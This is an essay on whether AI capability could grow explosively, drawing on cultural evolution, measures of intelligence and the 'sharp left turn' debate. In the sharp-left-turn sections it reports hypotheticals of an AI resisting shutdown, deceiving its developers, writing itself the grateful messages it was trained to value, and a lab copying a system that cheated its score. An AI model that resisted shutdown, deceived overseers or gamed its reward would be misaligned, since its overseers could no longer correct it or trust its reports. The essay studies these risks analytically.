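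In 2020 Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objected to the comparison with chimpanzees itself. Individual chimpanzees beat individual people on some tests of working memory. People differ mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate well within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits led to symbolic knowledge and technology that builds on earlier technology. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. The step from no physics to physics can happen only once, and later advances, however good, improve something that already exists.

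He supported this with chess, where Elo ratings predict who will win. A human beginner has a rating of around 300, the best human has reached 2,882, and some estimates put perfect play at around 3,600, so the best player is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. This is weaker evidence than it looks because chess has an upper limit. Perfect play can't do better than the rules allow, and good defence often secures a draw. Designing computer chips or running a company may have no limit so close to the best human performance.

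The essay *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (berglund, 2020) attributes the jump to a change in how improvement happened. Improvement first came from biological evolution, then from cultural evolution, which could pass on knowledge accurately and much faster. A slightly more intelligent AI would not set off a similar jump unless it came with a new mechanism of improvement. Possible mechanisms include an AI that rewrites its own code and very fast coordination between AI systems.

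| What mainly caused the human jump | Whose view | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better brains | Yudkowsky | Sudden growth in one system after an improvement in design |
| A growing stock of shared innovations | Hanson, Chollet, Vinding | Gradual growth across many systems |
| Selection that began to favour culture | Christiano | Gradual growth, unless developers overlook something important |
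| A new mechanism of improvement | berglund | Sudden growth only if AI gains a mechanism as new as culture was |

The contrast between one system and many is less clear for AI than for people. A company could run a hundred thousand copies of a model in one building and have them share discoveries only with each other. From outside, this would look like a single system pulling ahead, although skill would accumulate inside much as it does in a culture. Hanson's point about leaks then matters more than his point about small insights. The copies might supply thousands of small insights themselves, but rivals would not share in the gains if the discoveries stayed secret.

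### Where AI differs from a human population

People can't copy a skill from one head to another, whereas engineers can copy a model's weights exactly, flaws included, as often as they like. But this works only for the whole model. To move a single skill into a different model, or into a successor trained from scratch, they generally have to train that model on examples, and it may learn the skill imperfectly, as an apprentice would.

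AI systems also start with human culture, because developers train them on a huge amount of human writing. They don't need to repeat the step from having no accumulated knowledge to having some. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argued that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and that human progress became far quicker once people could pass on much of what they knew.

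Developers also train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that even perfect reuse of earlier training would save little, because each leading model uses several times more computing than the one before. If the factor is ten, all earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Human brains, by contrast, stayed roughly the same size from one generation to the next, so after a hundred generations people could have inherited knowledge from a hundred lifetimes of learning.

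This leaves out what AI systems learn after training. If an agent works out a better way to run an experiment, the discovery is lost when the task ends unless the agent writes it down or somebody trains a model on the record. As agents do more work, more knowledge could be lost this way, and a reliable way of keeping it might still produce a jump in capability like the human one. Pope's argument also depends on his account of human history. Many animals imitate their parents, so it is unclear whether people became so capable because they could pass on more knowledge or because something else, such as language, made that knowledge worth passing on.

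Developers can also run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. But these copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, unlike people, who bring different upbringings to a problem. A thousand copies may therefore be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand learners unless something makes them differ. Derex and Boyd's finding about partly connected populations suggests letting groups of copies work separately for a while before they compare results.

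The benefits of speed are also limited. A fast AI can think of a new way to prepare manioc in a second, but finding out whether the method slowly poisons people still takes years.

### When copying loses nothing

Henrich's formula shows how much exact copying could change. The table gives the average gain in skill per round, in units of β.

| Loss in copying, α | 1 learner | 1,000 learners | 1,000,000 learners | Smallest population that doesn't lose skill |
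|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7β | −6.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 616 |
| β | −0.4 | 6.5 | 13.4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1 |

When the loss is large, going from a thousand learners to a million speeds progress up about fifteenfold. With no loss, the same increase slightly less than doubles the speed, because the gain rises only with the logarithm of the population. A laboratory with a thousand perfect copies could double its pace by expanding to 1.8 million or by halving the length of each round. On this model, an AI's main advantage over a human culture would be that a round takes days or weeks rather than a generation.

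With a fixed number of learners, skill in the formula rises by the same amount every round, so the formula by itself does not produce an intelligence explosion either. Growth accelerates only if greater skill shortens the rounds, makes many more copies possible or makes better variants more likely.

Exact copying can also remove the variation that progress depends on. If every copy is identical and does the same work, β is zero as well as α, and nothing improves. The copies have to experiment, and most experiments fail. Even if α is seven times β, though, about one attempt in 1,100 improves on the original. In a village too small to make that many attempts, the skill declines when the master dies. But a laboratory with a single machine can save the original and reload it after each failure, until an attempt works.

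Diversion would then do much less harm. When α is 7β, progress slows by about three-quarters if 30% of a thousand learners turn to other interests and stop contributing, and skill begins to decline if 40% do. When nothing is lost in copying, losing 30% of the learners slows progress by only 5%, and losing 90% slows it by about 31%. These figures assume that some copies drop out completely. If every copy instead spends 30% of its time on something else, each round takes longer and progress slows by 30%.

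All of this assumes that learners can tell who is best. A laboratory usually has to judge by a score, and the more copies it tests, the more likely it is that the top one was lucky or found a way to cheat. If true skill and measurement error both follow a bell curve and vary equally, about half of the winner's apparent lead is error. People who chose the wrong master would copy him imperfectly and might soon drop his mistakes, but a laboratory copies its chosen version exactly, so a trick like H59's, or a goal nobody intended, could be in every copy by the next round.

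## What intelligence is and whether it can be put on a scale, 2007 to 2024

A laboratory that copies its best version needs a way to tell which version is best. Over two or three rounds, a test score may be good enough. But an intelligence explosion would involve a long series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, and the later ones may have little in common with the first. They might run a million times faster, take in different kinds of data and fail at tasks the early versions did well. To say that version fifty is more intelligent than version one, we need a quantity that both have.

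IQ doesn't provide a scale for machine intelligence. An IQ score gives a person's position within a group, because psychologists set the group's average at 100 and spread the scores along a bell curve. It is unclear which group a machine belongs to, and any group of machines would change with every new release.

### Adding up performance over every environment

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many experts' definitions into one, according to which intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

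Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.

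The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

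Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, weighted by simplicity, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

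Υ also does not depend on how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat had human abilities, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. By this standard, an AI that rewrites its code to give the same answers with half the computing has not become more intelligent.

The measure also can't distinguish a less able agent from one with different goals. Suppose a system could leave a maze in a minute but instead spends an hour mapping the dead ends. If the environment rewards only a quick exit, the system's score falls just as it would if the system had become worse at mazes. A laboratory that relied on such scores could mistake a change in goals for a loss of ability.

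### The choice of reference machine

In a toy version of the formula with only three environments, changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, even though the agents stay the same. Agent A is good at a simple coin-guessing game and agent B is good at chess. The second reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so a very short program is enough to describe chess on it.

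| Environment | Reward for A | Reward for B | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Maze | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chess | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Υ on machine 1** | **0.525** | **0.45** | | |
| **Υ on machine 2** | **0.3** | **0.6** | | |

Any two reference machines can simulate each other with a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of that program. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by up to a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine is simple.

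Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They construct an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that, on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent can.

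The best reply is that nobody would choose such a machine except to make this point, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But nobody has found a natural one. We could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. The reply is good enough for comparing very different agents, such as a chess computer and an AI that can do most office work. It helps less with two successive versions of the same system, because their scores may be so close that a small change in the weights reverses their order.

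A claim that a system has improved needs either a set of weights on environments or a limited range of them. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards what the first one does and punishes what the second one does.

### Skill and what it cost

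In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues for measuring intelligence only on tasks that matter to people. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive on Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked to find the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet therefore rejects the idea of a single absolute scale for all minds.

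He also separates intelligence from skill. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play extremely well. But its skill would come from the data its designers supplied, and it would have learned nothing that would help with another game.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For each task, his measure is roughly:

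skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of the solution the system contained before it started learning. Experience measures the relevant new information it receives while learning, and information that a slow learner fails to absorb is counted again the next time it receives it. Generalisation difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the solution is in neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Chollet then averages over tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones.

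With invented numbers, three systems that learn the same game might compare as follows.

| How the system learns | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a few games | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slowly, from many games | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| By practising every situation in the test | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |

The last system plays best but scores zero, because the test contains nothing it hasn't practised. The laboratory's system solved 62 of 100 research problems in March and 70 in April. If it trained on thousands of similar problems in between, it may likewise have gained skill without gaining intelligence in Chollet's sense. To find out, the laboratory could give both versions an unfamiliar kind of problem and count how many examples each needs to learn it.

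Passing on knowledge doesn't raise this score either. A system that starts with everything its predecessor discovered has higher priors, and less of the solution is new to it. By the same reasoning, cumulative culture could have greatly increased people's skills while leaving their intelligence about the same.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A more practical objection, in a dispute about self-improvement, is that an AI that needed a million failed attempts to learn chip design may still produce designs as useful or dangerous as those of a quick learner.

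Chollet could answer that research eventually reaches problems nobody has solved, for which no training data exists. This is a good reply where each attempt is slow or expensive. It is weaker where a computer can score attempts automatically, as in video games and some AI research, because a system can then generate its own practice data.

Chollet's measure still depends on someone choosing the tasks and deciding how to weight them, which he accepts. These choices are at least easier to discuss than the length of programs on a reference machine, because a critic can object, for example, that a test gives too much weight to mathematics and propose another weighting.

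### The same growth on three scales

Even if everybody agrees that each version is better than the last, they may not agree on how much better. That depends on the kind of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race.
- An interval scale also gives meaningful differences, but its zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
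- A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value twice another. Length and weight are examples.

We need at least an interval scale to say that intelligence rises by the same amount every year, and a ratio scale to say that it doubles. But a series of contests in which each new version of an AI beats the previous one establishes only the order of the versions.

| Month | Scale A | Scale B = 2^A | Scale C = 1 − 1/B |
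|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 0.984 |

All three scales rank the same systems in the same order, but intelligence grows steadily on scale A, doubles every month on scale B and levels off on scale C. If we know only the order, none of these descriptions is more correct than the others, so we learn nothing from the word "explosion" until somebody gives a reason for choosing one scale.

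In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) gives a more extreme example. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence of 1 and the best program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. If we measure 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs go from 1 to infinity. Hutter prefers the original scale because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5. That is sensible, but it relies on an intuition about the size of the steps, and people disagree about that size for broader kinds of intelligence.

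Relabelling also changes the exponent p, which determined how fast growth accelerates in the earlier model of diversion. Growth with p = 1 on scale B has p = 0 on scale A. The calculation that a system diverting 30% of its resources falls to 22% of total capability after two years therefore requires a ratio scale. On every scale, though, this system takes about 1.4 times as long to reach any given level, because that result depends only on the order of the levels.

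People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply by measuring a quantity that has a true zero, such as the number of working chip designs a system produces in a month. "Doubling" then has a definite meaning, although only for chip designs. They still have to show that growth in this quantity is evidence about the system's other abilities.

### Growth without a general measure

In 2010 David Chalmers proposed a way to argue for an intelligence explosion without defining general intelligence. His argument needs only one capacity that lets each system build a successor with more of it. If other capacities tend to increase with that one, they will grow too, and nobody has to combine them into a single score.

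For example, suppose we measure the capacity by how many useful improvements to AI training a system finds in a month. The first version finds 10 and uses them to build a version that finds 12. If every version improves on the last by 20%, the eleventh finds about 62. If better AI researchers also tend to be better at planning and at biology, those abilities rise as well.

The weak point is the assumption that capacities come together. In people, many mental abilities do, but a machine can have one without the rest. Early researchers expected that a program would need planning, learning and general reasoning to play chess well. People do use these abilities in chess, as Chollet points out, but programmers found shortcuts. A laboratory that selects its systems only for finding training improvements might likewise get systems that do little else.

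In Chalmers's defence, AI research is much broader than chess. It requires programming, mathematics, experimental design and some judgement about which problems are worth working on, so a single shortcut is less likely to be enough. His argument is therefore fairly strong for abilities close to AI research and weaker for distant ones, such as winning a negotiation. He still needs a scale, because one of his premises is that each increase is *proportionate* to the one before. Counting improvements per month provides a scale only if the improvements are of comparable size.

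### Observers with different clocks

Any count per month also depends on whose time is being measured. Hutter imagines a society of intelligent beings who live inside a computer simulation. If the society makes ten important inventions in each year of its own time, and engineers then run the whole simulation a thousand times faster, people outside will count 10,000 inventions a year and see a century of the society's history pass in about five weeks. The inhabitants will still count ten a year. If their surroundings speed up with them, they will notice a change only when they look at the outside world, which will seem to have slowed down.

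The engineers might instead use the extra computing to add inhabitants. The society could then invent more without any individual becoming more intelligent. Hutter leaves open whether the society as a whole would count as more intelligent, as with an ant colony.

He also expects outsiders to lose track of what is happening inside. At first they could record events and replay them slowly, but eventually there would be too much to record. Messages between the inhabitants might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information does. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might occur without anyone being able to observe it.

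This conclusion is most convincing for a society sealed off from the world. An AI company's systems have to deal with customers, suppliers and physical experiments, so part of their work moves at the outside world's pace. A three-month wait for chips would last 250 years for minds that run a thousand times faster. People outside could also measure effects without understanding the minds behind them, for example by counting new drugs or measuring the land taken up by data centres. Hutter himself warns that if the computers keep spreading, outsiders will soon have to compete with them for resources.

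### Whether growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines can have it, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence would grow explosively for long enough to far exceed that of humans. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, this takes less than 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that extending past curves isn't enough. A well-known 1960 model, for instance, predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way.

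People who expect an intelligence explosion don't have to claim that intelligence will become infinite, a result that may come from the choice of scale. They can make the weaker claim that, within a few years of the first human-level AI, machines will do every kind of intellectual work far better than people. This claim still needs strong evidence, but the steepness of a curve on an arbitrary scale is not an objection to it.

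Thorstad also gives reasons to expect progress to slow down, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problem rather than in who works on it.

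The best reply is that self-improving AI could also supply the extra research effort. Falling research productivity would then stop the acceleration only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than research effort. Thorstad's examples give good reason to expect ideas to become harder to find, but they don't show whether that difficulty would grow faster than research effort when machines do the research.

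Bottlenecks are another problem. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the last tenth can't shrink at all, the whole program becomes at most ten times as fast. This holds for a fixed program, but a system that redesigns itself might find a method that avoids the slow step. Even a tenfold gain would be very large. Physical limits matter too, and Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But knowing that growth must end doesn't tell us how far it can go first, and Hutter thought that computers in 2012 were still very far from what physics allows.

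Thorstad's last general objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible.

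However, the chess result depends on the scale. Chess programs improved linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent, because every 400 points multiply those odds by ten, if a draw counts as half a win. This is a good reply to the claim that performance *really* grew only linearly, but it doesn't show that intelligence grew exponentially. Neither Elo points nor odds measure the ability to design a better AI, which an intelligence explosion requires.

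Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's evidence. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in results, since Turing helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

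Chalmers can avoid the second problem by arguing about the ability to design AI instead of intelligence. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been large. The first point applies only to early computers, since the AI systems of 2026 can do some of the work of designing their successors. But we can't infer from one early success whether the tenth round of improvement would bring as much as the first.

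## What the change in human goals predicts for AI, 2022 to 2026

People are far more capable than the apes they descend from, and many of their aims no longer serve reproduction. Several writers on AI conclude from this that training can produce a mind whose goals differ from what the training rewarded. They add that people may not notice the difference until the mind becomes very capable.

### The sharp left turn

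The best-known version of this argument is Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects that some AI will begin to do well far outside its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It wouldn't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without being bred for rocket engineering. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn". Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines the phrase as an event in which a system's abilities carry over to many new domains while its alignment with its designers' goals does not.

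Soares's evidence is human history. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of genetic fitness, their success in passing on genes, because they couldn't think about it. Their human descendants can, but they didn't make genetic fitness their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

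He expects abilities to carry over because many kinds of training teach the same ways of thinking accurately. Someone who is wrong about where a river is shallow will have trouble crossing it, whatever his reason for crossing. No similar pressure pushes a mind towards one particular goal. If a woman would rather paint than have children, nothing corrects that preference except the slow effect of leaving fewer descendants.

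Soares imagines a team that uses many games to train a system to let certain characters remove it, so that it will also accept being switched off in real life. The system passes every test. Once it becomes capable enough to recognize that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals, it starts to resist and, where useful, to deceive the team.

Soares points out that none of this requires self-improvement, since people outdid every other animal without being able to redesign their brains. If he is right, the laboratory's system might build its archive because greater capability exposed a flaw from training.

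Soares's prediction is hard to test. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects a system to give good answers before the turn. He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of capability without a turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. AI systems have become much more capable since 2022, but without specified levels nobody can say whether that progress is evidence against his prediction.

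### People who want children

Most people want children, but hardly anybody tries to have as many as possible. "A lot of people want kids," in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point in reply to the objection that natural selection may have succeeded after all. Sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who cared only about spreading his genes would pay to donate. Most tyrants never used their power to father thousands of children.

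Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. It prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect nearly all parents would choose it once it had proved cheap and reliable. These parents would give up the genes they passed on and keep what they care about, which is a healthy child.

An AI might likewise come to value something that looks like kindness during training. With better technology, it might then find a version that no person would want. For example, a system that had learned to value grateful messages from users might write the messages itself.

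The DNA example depends on a guess about a technology that nobody has, and it is unclear what would count as success. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs people 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone until 2025. Whether DNA-free children would please Ev depends on what she wanted, and a reader can make up either answer. Natural selection had no intentions that people could fail to meet, but AI developers do have intentions, so the same question about an AI has a real answer.

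Byrnes also reports the opposite view, which he attributes to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that human drives still serve reproduction fairly well. People haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. This is a good reply to the claim that drives must soon lose all connection with what produced them. It is less reassuring about AI, because people might not survive a system that was only fairly close to what they wanted. The supplement mentions an AI that uses nearly all the resources in the universe for something pointless and keeps a few people on a small preserve.

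### Ice cream and monasteries

Ice cream and monasteries have different causes, though the argument treats them as the same kind of evidence. Genes couldn't give an ape the wish to leave descendants, because the ape had no concept of descendants. They produced drives that usually led to descendants, such as hunger, a taste for sugar and sexual desire. When people's surroundings changed, the same drives led to other outcomes. A couple stranded on an island with a warehouse of ice cream and contraceptives would show this effect without any culture.

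The couple probably wouldn't invent a vow of celibacy and devote their lives to copying manuscripts. People learn such aims from other people, often from someone who isn't their parent. So culture can spread an aim that no gene favoured, if the people who hold it attract enough learners.

The two causes lead to different predictions about AI. The ice-cream effect can occur in a single system if its training rewards a proxy. The monastery effect requires many systems that learn from each other, and it could produce goals that no training run had rewarded. Better training would help reduce the ice-cream effect, but to reduce the monastery effect, a laboratory would also have to control what its systems learn from each other. Soares and the supplement rely mainly on examples like ice cream.

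Byrnes adds cases where people alter their own drives, such as taking Ozempic because they dislike their hunger, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. Someone who takes Ozempic is acting on one wish, perhaps to be healthy, to weaken another. This is more like Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a mind that sorts out conflicting preferences than like a mind that protects a single goal. It is only weak evidence that final goals change, because the wish to be healthy was there before the drug.

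### How a costly aim can spread

Boyd and Richerson showed that a trait can spread through a population even though the people who have it raise fewer children. In a simplified version of their model, a child learns each trait either from its parents or from somebody else, such as a teacher, a priest or a friend. The model needs three numbers:

- h is the share of learning that comes from people other than parents.
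- s is the fraction by which the trait reduces transmission through parents, because people with the trait raise fewer children.
- b is the fraction by which the trait increases transmission through others, for instance because people without children have more time to teach.

While the trait is rare, it spreads if

hb > (1 − h)s

Suppose that devotion to a career reduces transmission through parents by 15% and increases transmission through non-parents by 30%, and that 40% of learning comes from non-parents. The gain is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the loss is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Devotion to a career therefore spreads by about 3% per generation, even though it leaves people with fewer descendants.

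| Share learned from non-parents, h | Gain, hb | Loss, (1 − h)s | Change per generation while rare | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −6% | The trait disappears |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.09 | +3% | Two-thirds of people have it |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.03 | +21% | Everybody has it |

With these values of b and s, the trait spreads whenever people learn more than a third of what they know from non-parents. Schools, printing and television all raise this share, h, so they can spread an aim that would otherwise decline, without making it any more attractive. At h = 0.4, the trait stops spreading once two-thirds of people have it. By then it no longer attracts learners much better than average, and families without it raise more than their share of children.

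The condition determines whether an aim spreads, but not how fast. A trait that grows 3% per generation takes about 23 generations, or nearly six centuries, to double. At 21%, it takes less than four. Culture can therefore explain a rapid change in what people want only if h is high, b is large, or people keep learning from each other throughout their lives.

The model also treats learning as a kind of inheritance, which Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, considers a metaphor that can mislead. Nettle uses the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

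change in average = effect of selection + average change in transmission

The effect of selection is positive if people with more of the trait influence more learners. The average change in transmission is how much learners differ, on average, from the people they learned from. Genes are copied so faithfully that this change is usually about zero, but people forget, simplify and adapt what they learn. In one of Nettle's simulations, complicated songs attracted more learners, yet songs became simpler over 20 generations because learners kept leaving out details.

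Family size could fall in the same way. Suppose people with large families attract slightly more imitators, which raises the average ideal family size by 0.1 children per generation, but each learner's ideal is 0.3 lower than that of the people they imitate. The average would then fall by 0.2 per generation even though selection favours large families. A laboratory could have the same problem if it always chose the system with the best goals and trained a successor on that system's work, because the training might distort the goals in the same direction each time. Copying the weights exactly would avoid this distortion.

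### Falling birth rates

Birth rates are the best available test of whether culture has spread aims that compete with reproduction. More than half of all countries now have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population steady without migration.

Some of the evidence for a cultural cause is geographical. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before France had much industry and long before modern contraceptives. Demographers at Princeton who mapped the later decline across Europe found that couples in neighbouring provinces with a shared language or culture tended to start limiting births at about the same time, even when the provinces' economies differed. In Brazil, economists found that birth rates fell after an area began to receive a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. In the interview *Robin Hanson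 on cultural evolution*, Hanson says that about half a dozen cultural trends directly contribute to the decline.

Other explanations for the fall in birth rates don't require people to have acquired a new goal. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that infant deaths fell first and birth rates somewhat later. Parents who had always wanted two surviving children needed fewer births to have them. Longer schooling made children more expensive, and better-paid work meant that mothers gave up more income by staying at home. In many rich countries, people still say in surveys that they want about two children, but they have fewer.

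Fewer infant deaths can't explain why families have become too small to replace the parents. Costs can explain part of that, but not easily why the decline followed linguistic borders. So there is fairly good evidence that small families spread partly because people learned from each other, but much weaker evidence that people's final goals changed. A Brazilian viewer may have learned from a soap opera that a small family is respectable, or that it leaves more money for each child, while still wanting what her mother wanted.

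Hanson sees falling birth rates as part of a wider problem he calls cultural drift. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that cultural evolution works only if behaviour varies enough and selection is strong enough, relative to how fast the environment changes and culture drifts by itself. If a hundred isolated valleys each had their own marriage customs, some customs could fail while the neighbouring valleys carried on. But if all the valleys shared the same customs, a harmful change would spread to everybody, leaving no group to show that another way works better.

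This could explain why harmful customs persist, but not why so many trends push birth rates down together. If the trends came from random drift, some should push birth rates up. Hanson himself calls the shared direction a puzzle. Nettle's second term suggests a possible answer, because if learners all changed what they learn in the same direction, they would produce a steady trend. Nobody has shown that this happened with family size.

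He also expects culture to be hard to repair deliberately. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he compares it to a telephone system that people hesitate to rip out because they don't know what else depends on it. An AI laboratory can undo changes more easily, since it can keep an old version of its system and go back to it.

Hanson's main worry is that innovation will stop as populations shrink. If so, human goals would eventually hold back cultural growth, much as diverting a share of resources holds back self-improvement. This may be too pessimistic, since in Henrich's model with α equal to 7β, halving the number of learners from a million slows progress by only about 9%. But that model leaves out the money and specialised institutions that modern research needs, so the true loss could be much larger.

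### Pope's objection

In April 2023 Pope argued that none of this history helps predict AI. He accepted that humans went through a sharp left turn, but he thought it had a cause that AI training lacks.

The change happened because culture began to preserve learning that had until then been lost at death. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two updates per second, or more than a billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection changes the genes only once in that time. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers put most of their computing into training one large model and keep the weights. They don't discard the results of a billion steps of learning and then make one small change to the design, as evolution did.

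To repeat the human case for the same reasons, Pope says, a developer would have to do three strange things:

1. Build a learning process inside the training process, with an objective that doesn't mention what people want.
2. Give the inner process about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one.
3. Let the inner process run without supervising it or interfering.

He compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about cars from a company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps.

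Pope separately argues that the human case doesn't show that a finished mind will change its goals when it enters a new situation. In his view, every person learns from scratch, rather than starting with a mind that natural selection trained on the savannah. A child in modern Tokyo learns from very different experiences than a child did 100,000 years ago, and so comes to want different things, as one would expect of two AI systems trained on different data.

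Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress in AI, which could come from AIs that do AI research or from AIs that collect and improve their own training data. He considers the second route riskier because models trained on the work of earlier models could move away from human values in ways that are hard to predict, though he thinks this risk is manageable. It is close to the monastery effect, so even Pope accepts that something like that effect could occur in AI.

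### Replies to Pope

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied in 2023 that animals already pass on much of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and about 10% of the neurons in certain parts of a monkey's brain respond both when it performs a hand movement and when it sees another perform it. He asked why other species hadn't already passed on more knowledge if doing so was so valuable.

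He suggests that animals may have had enough capacity to learn from each other but lacked something worth copying. In his thought experiment, any ancestor who exactly repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Many animals could pass on a string that short, but nothing happens until one stumbles on it, and then change comes quickly. If human culture began this way, AI might also change suddenly after finding a missing piece.

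A commenter answered that animals pass on much less than people do and don't improve it from one generation to the next. This is a reasonable defence of Pope's general picture, but Kulveit needs to show only that nobody knows the cause of the human jump well enough to rule it out in AI, and he does. He also observes that genes kept the behaviour of every other species mostly in line with reproduction. If he is right, proxy drives alone rarely cause a large departure, and culture or reasoning has to change the situation first.

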